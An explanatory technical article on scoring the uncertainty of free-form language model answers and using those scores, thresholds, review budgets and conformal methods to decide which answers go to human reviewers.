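# Estimating uncertainty in free-form language model outputs to trigger human review

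## What is being estimated when a model writes free text

Uncertainty estimation assigns each language model output a score that tracks how likely the output is to be wrong. This is hardest for free-form output, which is text the model composes itself, such as an answer or a summary, rather than a choice from a fixed list of labels. False free-form text reads as fluently as true text, and an organization that relies on it in volume has too few people to check every line. With a good score, the organization can send doubtful outputs to a human reviewer before release (escalation) and release the rest unread.

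Some uncertainty scores compare repeated answers to the same question. Others use a confidence figure that the model gives when asked, or numbers from inside the network. These scores do not all estimate the same thing, and the differences come from how a model produces text.

### Tokens, sampling and the served answer

A language model writes one token at a time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a token as a word-piece, often three or four characters long, though very common sequences and important words such as numbers typically get their own token. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) cites an OpenAI tokenizer with a vocabulary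 of 199,997 entries. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-text marker.

Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Each complete answer is called a sample. A setting called temperature rescales the probabilities before each draw. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and the result is called the greedy answer. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model.

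Most studies measure uncertainty at one temperature and judge correctness at another. Farquhar and colleagues compute their uncertainty score from ten samples drawn at temperature 1. They then draw one more answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer, and mark it right or wrong. This setup mimics a deployment in which the user sees only the low-temperature answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms and add. For an answer s made of tokens s₁ to sₙ and a prompt x:

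log P(s | x) = log P(s₁ | x) + log P(s₂ | s₁, x) + … + log P(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x)

Each term on the right is a token's log-probability, which is 0 if the token was certain and more negative the less likely it was.

### Why a classifier's probability does not carry over

A program that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" gives a probability for each class, and the larger of the two is an obvious measure of confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the probability of the whole generated sequence as the counterpart for text. This takes almost no computation if the provider returns token probabilities. But unlike the classes, which are mutually exclusive, different strings can express the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all give the same answer to the same question, so the probability of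 that answer is divided among them.

*On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives a small example in which a model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The first token is "vatican" with probability 0.8. After it, the text ends with probability 0.6 or continues with "city" with probability 0.4. The string "vatican" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for everything else. A reader would accept both strings as the same answer, with a combined probability of 0.8, yet the likelier string has less than half of the total probability. If the model spread that 0.8 evenly over ten phrasings, each would have a probability of only 0.08.

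An answer's joint probability also depends on its length. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has a joint probability of about 0.59 and a fifty-token answer about 0.005, and neither figure measures whether the answer is true. Even between answers of equal length, joint probability is an unreliable guide to truth because a model can assign high likelihood to fluent but false text. For this reason, *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses log-probabilities only as one input to a separate estimate of success.

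### Naive entropy and length normalization

The probability of one answer also leaves out what else the model might have written. Entropy takes in the alternatives. For a prompt x it is

H(x) = −Σ P(s | x) log P(s | x)

where the sum runs over every possible text s. The value is near 0 when one text takes almost all the probability, and it grows as more texts become similarly likely. Nobody can list every text, so in practice one draws M samples and averages their negative log-probabilities. Computed over exact strings like this, the quantity goes by the name of naive entropy, or token-level entropy.

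Longer answers have lower log-probabilities, which raises the entropy. The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens to give a mean per token. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the negative of that mean. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalization but acknowledge that it has "some empirical success" and little theoretical justification. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it an ad-hoc solution.

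Length normalization gives every token equal weight, and *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes that one unusual word can pull down the score of an otherwise likely answer. The scores also stop being probabilities. In the Vatican example, if one leaves out the end marker, as is common, "vatican" gets 0.8 and "vatican city" gets the square root of 0.32, about 0.57, which add up to more than 1. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested how much this matters on 500 trivia questions with falcon-40b-instruct, an open model. Their uncertainty score was the probability left over for answers that no sample contained (0.2 in the example). With unnormalized probabilities and the end marker included, this score did about as well as naive entropy, and it still worked well with a single sample. With length normalization and no end marker, it was the worst method they tried, and it got worse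 as they drew more samples.

### Four things a score might measure

Naive entropy measures uncertainty about wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar and colleagues, gives an example in which LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked which construction sector covers refineries and power plants. The samples all named the industrial sector but phrased it differently, and naive entropy was high enough to flag the answer as unreliable. When the same model was asked the function of a protein called STARD10, the samples named cell movement, meiosis and the breakdown of fats. Naive entropy was high again, this time with good reason. A blog post of the same title by OATML, the research group behind the paper, describes the difference as one between many ways to say the same thing and many different things to say.

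Only the STARD10 case shows uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy estimates this uncertainty by grouping samples with the same meaning before computing entropy.

A reviewer wants to know the chance that a particular answer is wrong, which is different from uncertainty about meaning. Suppose seven of ten samples give Edinburgh as the capital of Scotland and three give Glasgow. The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever city the user receives, although Edinburgh deserves more trust. A score for the answer itself has to depend on which answer was given. One such score is the share of samples that agree with the answer, which is 0.7 for Edinburgh and 0.3 for Glasgow.

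One can also estimate, before the model answers, the chance that it can answer the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe an earlier method, P(IK), short for "I know", in which a model is trained to predict from a question whether it would answer correctly. This is useful for deciding which questions to keep away from a model. It is a poor substitute for checking the answer, because a model that gets a question right nine times in ten may have got it wrong this time, and a model with no relevant knowledge still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

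The literature also often distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty (inherent randomness) from epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge). Farquhar and colleagues set this distinction aside, as do Herbold and Lemmerich. This does little harm when deciding what to escalate, since either kind can produce a wrong answer.

### Kinds of error

A factual error is a false statement about the world, such as the wrong year for a treaty. A reasoning error is a bad step from premises that may all be true, as when a model takes the right numbers from a word problem but subtracts where it should divide. A reviewer needs a reference to find a factual error, but has to follow the steps to find a reasoning error because the final answer may look reasonable on its own.

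Errors also differ in whether they recur. Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different mutant of the same protein. The test for a confabulation is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

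A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats when sampled again. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, or it may apply the same faulty method each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the greedy answer and draw fifteen further samples at temperature 0.5. They count a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error only if all fifteen samples match its meaning. The classification therefore depends on the settings, and with more samples or a higher temperature, some of these errors would no longer count as consistent.

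Both factual and reasoning errors can either vary between samples or recur across them. A slip in arithmetic may vary from sample to sample, as a half-learned date does, while a wrong method or a widespread myth tends to recur. Farquhar and colleagues therefore include elementary-school word problems in their tests but exclude systematic reasoning failures from their method's scope.

Whether an error recurs across samples strongly affects how likely it is to be escalated. If the Sotorasib samples split evenly between G12C and G12D, the entropy over meanings is ln 2, about 0.69. If every sample gives G12D, the entropy is 0, the same as when every sample gives the correct G12C. A score based on disagreement between samples cannot separate those two cases, and drawing more samples does not help. An error on which fourteen of fifteen samples agree is also among the outputs that look safest, with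 an entropy of about 0.24, compared with 2.71 if all fifteen differed. Tan and colleagues expect token probabilities to have a similar weakness, because an answer that a model gives every time is likely to have a high probability.

### AUROC and calibration

Confidence scores are usually evaluated by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.691 for naive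 entropy over five datasets and six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Because the AUROC covers the whole ranking, two scoring methods with the same AUROC can still differ in how many errors they place among the few percent of answers with the lowest confidence, which may be all that reviewers have time to read.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A score is calibrated if answers given 80% turn out right 80% of the time. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

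ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets 70 right, and assigns 60% to another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0 and the ECE is 0.1. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A low ECE does not make a score useful for choosing which answers to review. A model that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its score has no resolution, meaning it does not separate answers that are likely to be right from the rest. Entropy can rank answers well, but it is not a probability, so calibration does not apply until someone fits a conversion from entropy to accuracy.

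### What each signal needs

Which scores a deployer can compute depends on what the model's provider exposes. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues distinguish black-box methods, which use only the generated text, from white-box methods, which also use token probabilities or internal states. In practice it helps to split the white-box group, since some providers return log-probabilities but not internal states. Deployers who run the model themselves can also read its internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* argues that these activations hold detail that is lost in the final conversion into token probabilities.

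| Signal | Access to the model | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A request that the model state its confidence |
| Self-consistency | Text only | Several samples |
| Semantic entropy, discrete form | Text only | Several samples and a test for equal meaning |
| Semantic entropy, standard form | Log-probabilities | Several samples and a test for equal meaning |
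| Naive entropy | Log-probabilities | Several samples |
| P(True) | Log-probabilities | A follow-up question on whether the answer is true |
| Probe | Internal activations | Answers already marked right or wrong, for training |

When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4 did not expose output probabilities or hidden states. For that model, they could therefore compute only the discrete form of semantic entropy and had to drop naive entropy and their probe-like baseline.

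Since then, access has widened for some models and narrowed for others. Microsoft lists temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini generation of reasoning models, and OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, mostly with reasoning switched off, though some requests for alternative tokens failed with server errors. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. A later user report, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, says they work on Gemini 2.5 Flash but are missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash.

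Deployers can no longer always choose the temperature, either. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A deployer can still send the same prompt to such a model several times and compare the texts, but cannot follow Farquhar and colleagues in pairing a low-temperature answer with high-temperature samples.

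## Turning a score into a decision to ask a human

To trigger human review, an uncertainty score needs a rule that decides which answers to send to reviewers. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) divides the process into five steps: solve, score, select, intervene and release. The model writes an answer, and a scoring method gives it a number (here, higher means more trustworthy). A selection rule then sends some answers to reviewers, who confirm, correct or withhold them. The rest go straight to the user, including any wrong answers that scored well.

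*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the selection step to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should decline to classify, given the penalties for a mistake and for declining. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) later framed the problem as a trade-off between the error rate and the share of inputs that get an answer. Researchers call this selective prediction and usually say that the model "abstains", which means escalating to a human when reviewers are available.

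### Thresholds and budgets

A threshold policy escalates every answer that scores below a fixed number, so the workload varies and may sometimes include half of the answers. A budget policy keeps the workload constant. If reviewers can read 200 answers out of 1,000, they read the 200 with the lowest scores. The cutoff then varies, so reviewers sometimes read answers that are nearly all correct and at other times release doubtful answers without review.

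A budget policy only needs scores that rank the answers well. Gulati and Wunder point out that transforming the scores doesn't change which answers are selected, as long as their order stays the same. So it doesn't matter that entropy is not a probability, or that a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence. Ties do matter, because the scores don't rank tied answers. If a model gives 50 answers a confidence below 90% and another 600 a confidence of exactly 90%, a budget of 200 reviews covers the 50 and leaves 150 to be picked at random from the 600.

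Ranking also requires a batch of answers. If each answer has to be sent immediately, the deployer can escalate any that score below the 20th percentile of recent scores. This threshold is based on the workload, so it still requires no calibration. Calibration becomes necessary when the deployer treats scores as probabilities, for example by escalating every answer with less than an 86% chance of being correct.

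### When a review is worth its cost

A threshold of that kind can come from costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, supposes that an answer has probability q of being correct, an error causes a loss L, a review costs c, and an answer is still wrong after review with probability r_H. Releasing the answer unread has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + r_H·L. Review is the cheaper option when

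c + r_H·L < (1 − q)·L

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r_H − c/L

With c = 2, L = 50 and r_H = 0.1, the threshold is 1 − 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.86. An answer with q = 0.80 has an expected loss of 10 if released and 7 if reviewed, so it should go to a reviewer. An answer with q = 0.95 has an expected loss of 2.5 if released and 7 if reviewed, so it should be released. If L were only 2, the threshold would be negative and no answer would be worth reviewing.

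Even if reviews were free, the threshold in this example could not exceed 0.9. The example uses the same r_H for every reviewed answer, which means that reviewers turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose instead that reviewers leave correct answers alone and miss 10% of the wrong ones. The chance of an error after review is then 0.1 × (1 − q), and the threshold rises to 1 − c/(0.9L), or about 0.956. A deployer who has measured only an overall reviewer error rate can't tell which threshold to use.

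Poor calibration can make the rule release answers that should be reviewed. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, the deployer releases them at an expected loss of 10 each, when review would have reduced it to 7. And if the rule flags 400 answers but reviewers can read only 200, the deployer must again work within a fixed review budget. Lonkar includes such a cap on review capacity and warns that a system does not qualify for unattended use if no threshold meets every constraint. Lonkar also warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

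### Reliability and resolution

A single number, the Brier score, takes in both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) credits Murphy (1973) and Spiegelhalter (1986) with splitting it into parts. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. Let w_k be the share of answers in bin k, p_k their stated confidence, a_k their accuracy, and a the accuracy over all answers. Then

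Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is called reliability, although it measures an error and is zero for a calibrated score. The second, resolution, is larger when the bins differ more in accuracy. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in two steps. Within a bin, the expected squared error is (p_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). The average of a_k(1 − a_k) over bins equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the bin accuracies, and that variance is the resolution.

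In the earlier example, the model's stated confidence is 90% on 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% on another 100, of which 60 are right. Overall accuracy is 0.65. Reliability is 0.02, resolution is 0.0025 and uncertainty is 0.2275, for a Brier score of 0.245. A model with the same accuracy that gives 65% for every answer has a better Brier score, 0.2275, but its identical confidences don't help in choosing what to review. Someone choosing a score for a budget policy should therefore compare resolution or error recall rather than the total Brier score.

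Poor reliability is also easier to repair than poor resolution. Given labelled answers, a deployer can fit a function that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. If the function preserves the order of the scores, the ranking doesn't change. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measures reliability and resolution separately in two reasoning models. It finds that verbalized confidence is less reliable than a probe, with a large error from overconfidence, and also has lower resolution. Recalibration would fix the overconfidence but not the lower resolution.

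### What a fixed budget catches

Under a budget policy, the useful measures are error recall (the share of all wrong outputs that end up among those reviewed) and residual risk (the error rate among outputs released without review). Gulati and Wunder show that either one determines the other, given the budget and the prevalence of errors, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong:

residual risk = prevalence × (1 − error recall) / (1 − budget)

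Residual risk is the share of outputs that are wrong and unreviewed, divided by the share that are unreviewed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers read 200. If those 200 include 45 of the errors, 55 errors remain among the 800 unreviewed answers, a residual risk of 6.9%. If the deployer picks the 200 at random, they include about 20 errors, and the remaining 80 give a residual risk of 10%, the same as with no review. Random review still corrects some answers, but it doesn't lower the error rate among the rest.

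A recall of 45% is realistic. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company filings. At a 20% budget, a probe caught 45% of the errors, P(True) caught 37%, and random selection caught 20%. The model was wrong on 30.1% of the questions, so by the identity the residual risk is about 20.7% with the probe, about 23.7% with P(True), and 30.1% with random selection. The probe's eight-point advantage in recall over P(True) therefore lowers residual risk by about three points, and would lower it by only one if the prevalence of errors were 10%.

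No score could have brought the residual risk on those questions down to 10% within that budget. Even if all the reviewed answers were wrong, errors would make up 12.6% of the rest. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general limit. If a share μ of outputs is wrong and the target for residual risk is α, reviewers must see at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

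of the outputs, and they need that few only if the score puts every error ahead of every correct answer. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA and a 10% target, the minimum is 22%. Kotte averaged the error rates of five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA they were wrong 44% of the time, which puts the minimum at 38%. On NQ Open, which consists of real search queries, they were wrong 80% of the time and the minimum was 78%. Estimating μ from a few hundred labelled answers takes far less work than building a score, and it may show that the plan cannot succeed.

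### Why AUROC can hide a difference at 5%

Most studies report AUROC rather than recall at a stated budget. To see how the two relate, line up all answers from the lowest score to the highest. Reviewers reach a given wrong answer once the budget exceeds the share of answers ahead of it in the queue. Averaged over every budget from 0 to 1, recall therefore equals 1 minus the average position of the wrong answers. On average, half of the other wrong answers stand ahead of a given one, as does a share 1 − AUROC of the correct answers. This leads to the identity that Gulati and Wunder prove:

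average recall over all budgets = prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC

At a fixed prevalence, AUROC is a rescaled average of recall over all review budgets. A budget of 80% counts as much as a budget of 5%, although few organizations would review that many answers.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Score A puts 50 of the errors at the front of the review queue and scatters the other 50 at random among the correct answers. Score B spreads all 100 errors evenly through the half of the correct answers that it rates less reliable. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Reviewing the first 50 answers catches 50 errors with A and about 9 with B, while reviewing the first 550 catches about 76 with A and all 100 with B. Gulati and Wunder found a milder case with Qwen2.5 7B on school word problems, where two scores had statistically indistinguishable AUROCs but one caught 9.3 percentage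 points more of the errors when 5% of answers were reviewed.

### Risk–coverage curves and target calibration error

A risk–coverage curve plots residual risk at every budget against coverage, the share of outputs released, which is 1 minus the budget. In the five-answer example used earlier to illustrate AUROC, the correct answers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the wrong ones scored 0.6 and 0.3. If the deployer releases them one at a time, from most to least confident, the residual risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and then 2/5. It falls at the fourth release because that answer is correct. Releasing more answers can therefore lower the error rate, which makes it harder to guarantee the error rate at a given threshold.

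The area under the curve, here the average of the five values, is 0.197. Even a perfect ranking, which puts both wrong answers last, has an area of 0.13. The difference, about 0.067, is the excess area (E-AURC), which Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use to compare scores in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Subtracting the perfect ranking's area keeps a score from looking bad merely because the model makes many errors. Like AUROC, however, the excess area averages over operating points that a deployer may never use.

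Phillips and colleagues also report target calibration error (TCE), which is closer to what a deployer experiences. They choose a target residual risk, set the threshold on one set of labelled answers, and measure the residual risk on another. TCE is the average absolute gap between the target and measured risks over a range of targets, from 5% to 30% in their tests. If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produce residual risks of 9%, 12% and 15%, the gaps are 4, 2 and 0 points and the TCE is 2 points. An overcautious threshold adds to the TCE as much as an unsafe one, so the direction of the gaps matters too. With some scores, strict targets can be met only if reviewers read nearly every answer.

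### Setting a threshold on labelled data

Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds using answers already marked right or wrong. They sort these answers by score and release as many as they can while keeping the observed error rate among the released ones at or below the target. The scores need no calibration in advance, because the labelled answers show the error rate at each threshold.

But the observed error rate is only an estimate. If a deployer checks 100 released answers and finds no errors, the true rate may still be as high as 3%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For n independent answers with no errors, Lonkar gives this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) and calculates that it takes about 2,995 such answers to bring it below 0.1%. Answers about the same document or from the same template are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent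 answers. The estimate is even less reliable if the deployer tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, because this tends to select a threshold that passed by luck.

One remedy, proposed in Kotte's *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error rate meets the target. Kotte's simplest bound adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of labelled answers that the threshold would release and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 500 answers, 5% of them wrong, and δ = 0.1, the bound is 10.5%, which just fails a 10% target. With 1,000 answers and the same error rate, the bound is 8.9%, which passes. Kotte tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, which keeps the chance of certifying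 a bad threshold within δ.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal risk control also sets the threshold on labelled answers, but it controls an average loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Each answer gets a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it is wrong and released and 0 otherwise. Given n labelled answers and a target α, the procedure chooses the most permissive threshold at which their losses sum to no more than α(n + 1) − 1. With 999 labelled answers and a 5% target, the threshold may let through up to 49 errors. Subtracting 1 allows for the next answer having the maximum loss. The expected loss on that answer is then at most α even if the score is poor, though a poor score sends more answers to review.

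The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled answers and the new one could have arrived in any order with the same probability. This holds for independent draws from one population but generally fails when the topic, user group or model version changes. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of them.

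The standard procedure also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all outputs that are both wrong and released meets this requirement, but residual risk can rise, as the five answers above show, because a stricter threshold also reduces the number of released answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore treats the error rate among released answers as a separate problem and gives a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples. For finite samples, Angelopoulos uses a loss of 1 for a released error, 0 for a released correct answer and α for a withheld answer. The expected loss exceeds α by at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1), where K is the largest number of ranks the threshold moves when one labelled answer is left out. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration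 for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that residual risk is at most α plus this excess divided by the share of answers released. With a 10% target, 999 labelled answers, an average K of 10 and half of the answers released, the residual risk is at most 13.6%.

Wang and colleagues constructed an exact counterexample to an earlier method that picks the most permissive threshold to pass a test on the labelled data. In the counterexample, the true error rate exceeds the target even though the draws are independent. Their replacement starts from a threshold with a certified safety margin and relaxes it by a limited number of ranks. Its guarantee still holds only on average over the labelled sets a deployer might have drawn, so the threshold a particular deployer gets may miss the target.

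*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed threshold with a conformal one on three open models, with a target error rate of 10%. The fixed threshold released about 90% of answers.

| Model | Error rate with no review | Fixed threshold: error rate | Fixed threshold: trials over target | Conformal: error rate | Conformal: share released | Conformal: trials over target |
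|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 8.7% | 14.2% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 100% | 5.4% | 29.4% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 13.6% | 99.8% | 6.7% | 69.5% | 9.0% |

The conformal threshold kept the average error rate below the target for all three models, though for Gemma this meant withholding seven answers in ten. The error rate still exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, above the paper's 5% limit for success.

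### A learned escalation rule in content moderation

A deployer can train a small model to combine several scores. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a policy. The language model outputs one of four labels rather than free-form text: yes, no, inconclusive for lack of evidence, or inconclusive because the policy is unclear. They trained a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights, to estimate the probability that the label was correct. Its inputs were the probabilities of the label tokens, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it had chosen an "inconclusive" label. They then chose the threshold that minimized cost on a held-out part of the training data.

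The text dataset had 1,680 English posts, and the authors fixed the number of wrong labels in its test set at 150 out of about 900. For GPT-4o mini, the combined score raised the AUROC to 0.935, from 0.836 for the best single signal. Escalations fell from 331 under the lowest-cost single-signal policy to 148, and the reported costs imply that both policies caught about 100 of the 150 wrong labels. With GPT-4o, the AUROC hardly changed (0.905 to 0.906). Escalations fell from 275 to 151, mostly because the threshold was more permissive, and the number of errors caught fell from about 120 to about 93. Results were mixed on 1,500 videos in 12 languages, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the combined score ranked errors worse than single signals did.

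The dollar savings are less trustworthy than these counts. Bachar and colleagues priced a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error, using reviewers' pay and an estimate of business lost through mistakes. Their formula adds the cost of every missed error and subtracts the same amount for every error caught, so it counts the avoided loss twice. They report a cost of $38 for GPT-4o mini, against $127 for releasing everything. Counting each loss once gives about $123. Under the cost rule, with error-free reviewers and c/L = 0.64, a review saves money only if the label has less than a 36% chance of being correct. About a third of the escalated labels were correct, so reviewing them saved little.

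Combining signals and choosing a threshold by cost can also be applied to free-form output, but the label probabilities, the strongest signals in the study, do not carry over directly.

### Likely wrongness and the value of a review

All of these policies send the answers most likely to be wrong to reviewers first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste a limited budget. A very suspicious answer may be hard to correct, while a moderately suspicious one may contain a wrong number that a reviewer can replace straight from the cited table. They propose to rank answers by

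review value = risk × correctability × impact / review cost

where correctability is a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly the available evidence points to a single fix. In their scheme an overstated claim has a correctability of 0.09 and an impact of 2, and a wrong number has 1 and 1. At equal review cost, an overstated claim with a risk of 0.9 has a value of 0.16, and a wrong number with a risk of 0.5 has a value of 0.5, so the number goes first.

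The cost rule leads to a similar conclusion if r_H varies between answers. The expected gain from a review is (1 − q − r_H)L − c. If an answer has a 60% chance of being wrong before review and a 50% chance after, the gain is 0.1L − c. If another has a 30% chance before review and only a 2% chance after, because reviewers nearly always fix such errors, the gain is 0.28L − c.

Park and colleagues compared ranking by risk with ranking by review value on 720 answers built from public financial and scientific datasets, half of them deliberately made wrong. At a 20% budget, reviewers see 144 answers, so at least 60% of the 360 errors must go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%. But the risk queue contained about 43 errors that the benchmark's rules count as repairable, while the review-value queue contained about 102. After repair, 88.1% of all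 errors remained with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

This result depends heavily on how the authors built the benchmark. They created the errors artificially, set correctability by hand for each type of error, and decided by rule which errors count as repairable, with no human reviewers involved. Raising the two components of correctability by 0.2 erased the advantage. The new ranking also increased the impact-weighted share of wrongness left unreviewed from 54.9% to 66.8%, because the most serious types of error had low correctability. A reviewer who cannot repair such an answer can still withhold it, but the benchmark doesn't count that as a benefit.

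## Self-consistency and semantic entropy

All of these review policies start from an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. One way to estimate this without labelled data is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answer changes. This relies on the assumption that repeated answers agree if the model has learned the relevant fact and vary if it has not.

### Counting matching answers

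Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree. A deployer sends the same prompt to the model, say, ten times and extracts the final answer from each sample. The deployer then counts how many match the most common answer or, as in the earlier example of Edinburgh and Glasgow, the answer the user will receive. The second count is better if the deployer serves a separate low-temperature answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol. If 18 of 20 samples give acetaminophen, that answer scores 0.9.

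Extracting answers works when they have a short standard form. The solution to a math word problem ends in a number, so software can take the last number in each sample and treat "1,200" and "1200.0" as equal. The reasoning steps can differ without affecting the count of matching answers, although agreement on the result does not show that the steps were sound. Names take more effort because "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" have to match. A paragraph has no final answer. Two summaries of the same contract will almost never match word for word, and they may agree on the parties but disagree on the termination date.

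The score is also coarse and noisy. With ten samples, it can change only in steps of 0.1, so many answers tie. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share in ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so shares of 0.6 and 0.8 are both common.

### The semantic entropy algorithm

Semantic entropy extends self-consistency to whole sentences. It tests whether sampled answers mean the same thing instead of comparing their strings, and computes the entropy over meanings instead of the share of answers that match. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and most later work uses the version in the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues.

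Farquhar and colleagues first ask the model for "a single brief but complete sentence" and sample ten answers at temperature 1. To exclude very unlikely tokens, they limit each draw to the 50 most likely tokens (top-K sampling) and to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9 (nucleus sampling).

Next, the software groups the answers by meaning, using entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer joins a cluster if entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new one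 if it matches none.

A second model judges entailment between answers. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to classify pairs of sentences. They also tried general-purpose language models, which they asked whether one answer entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

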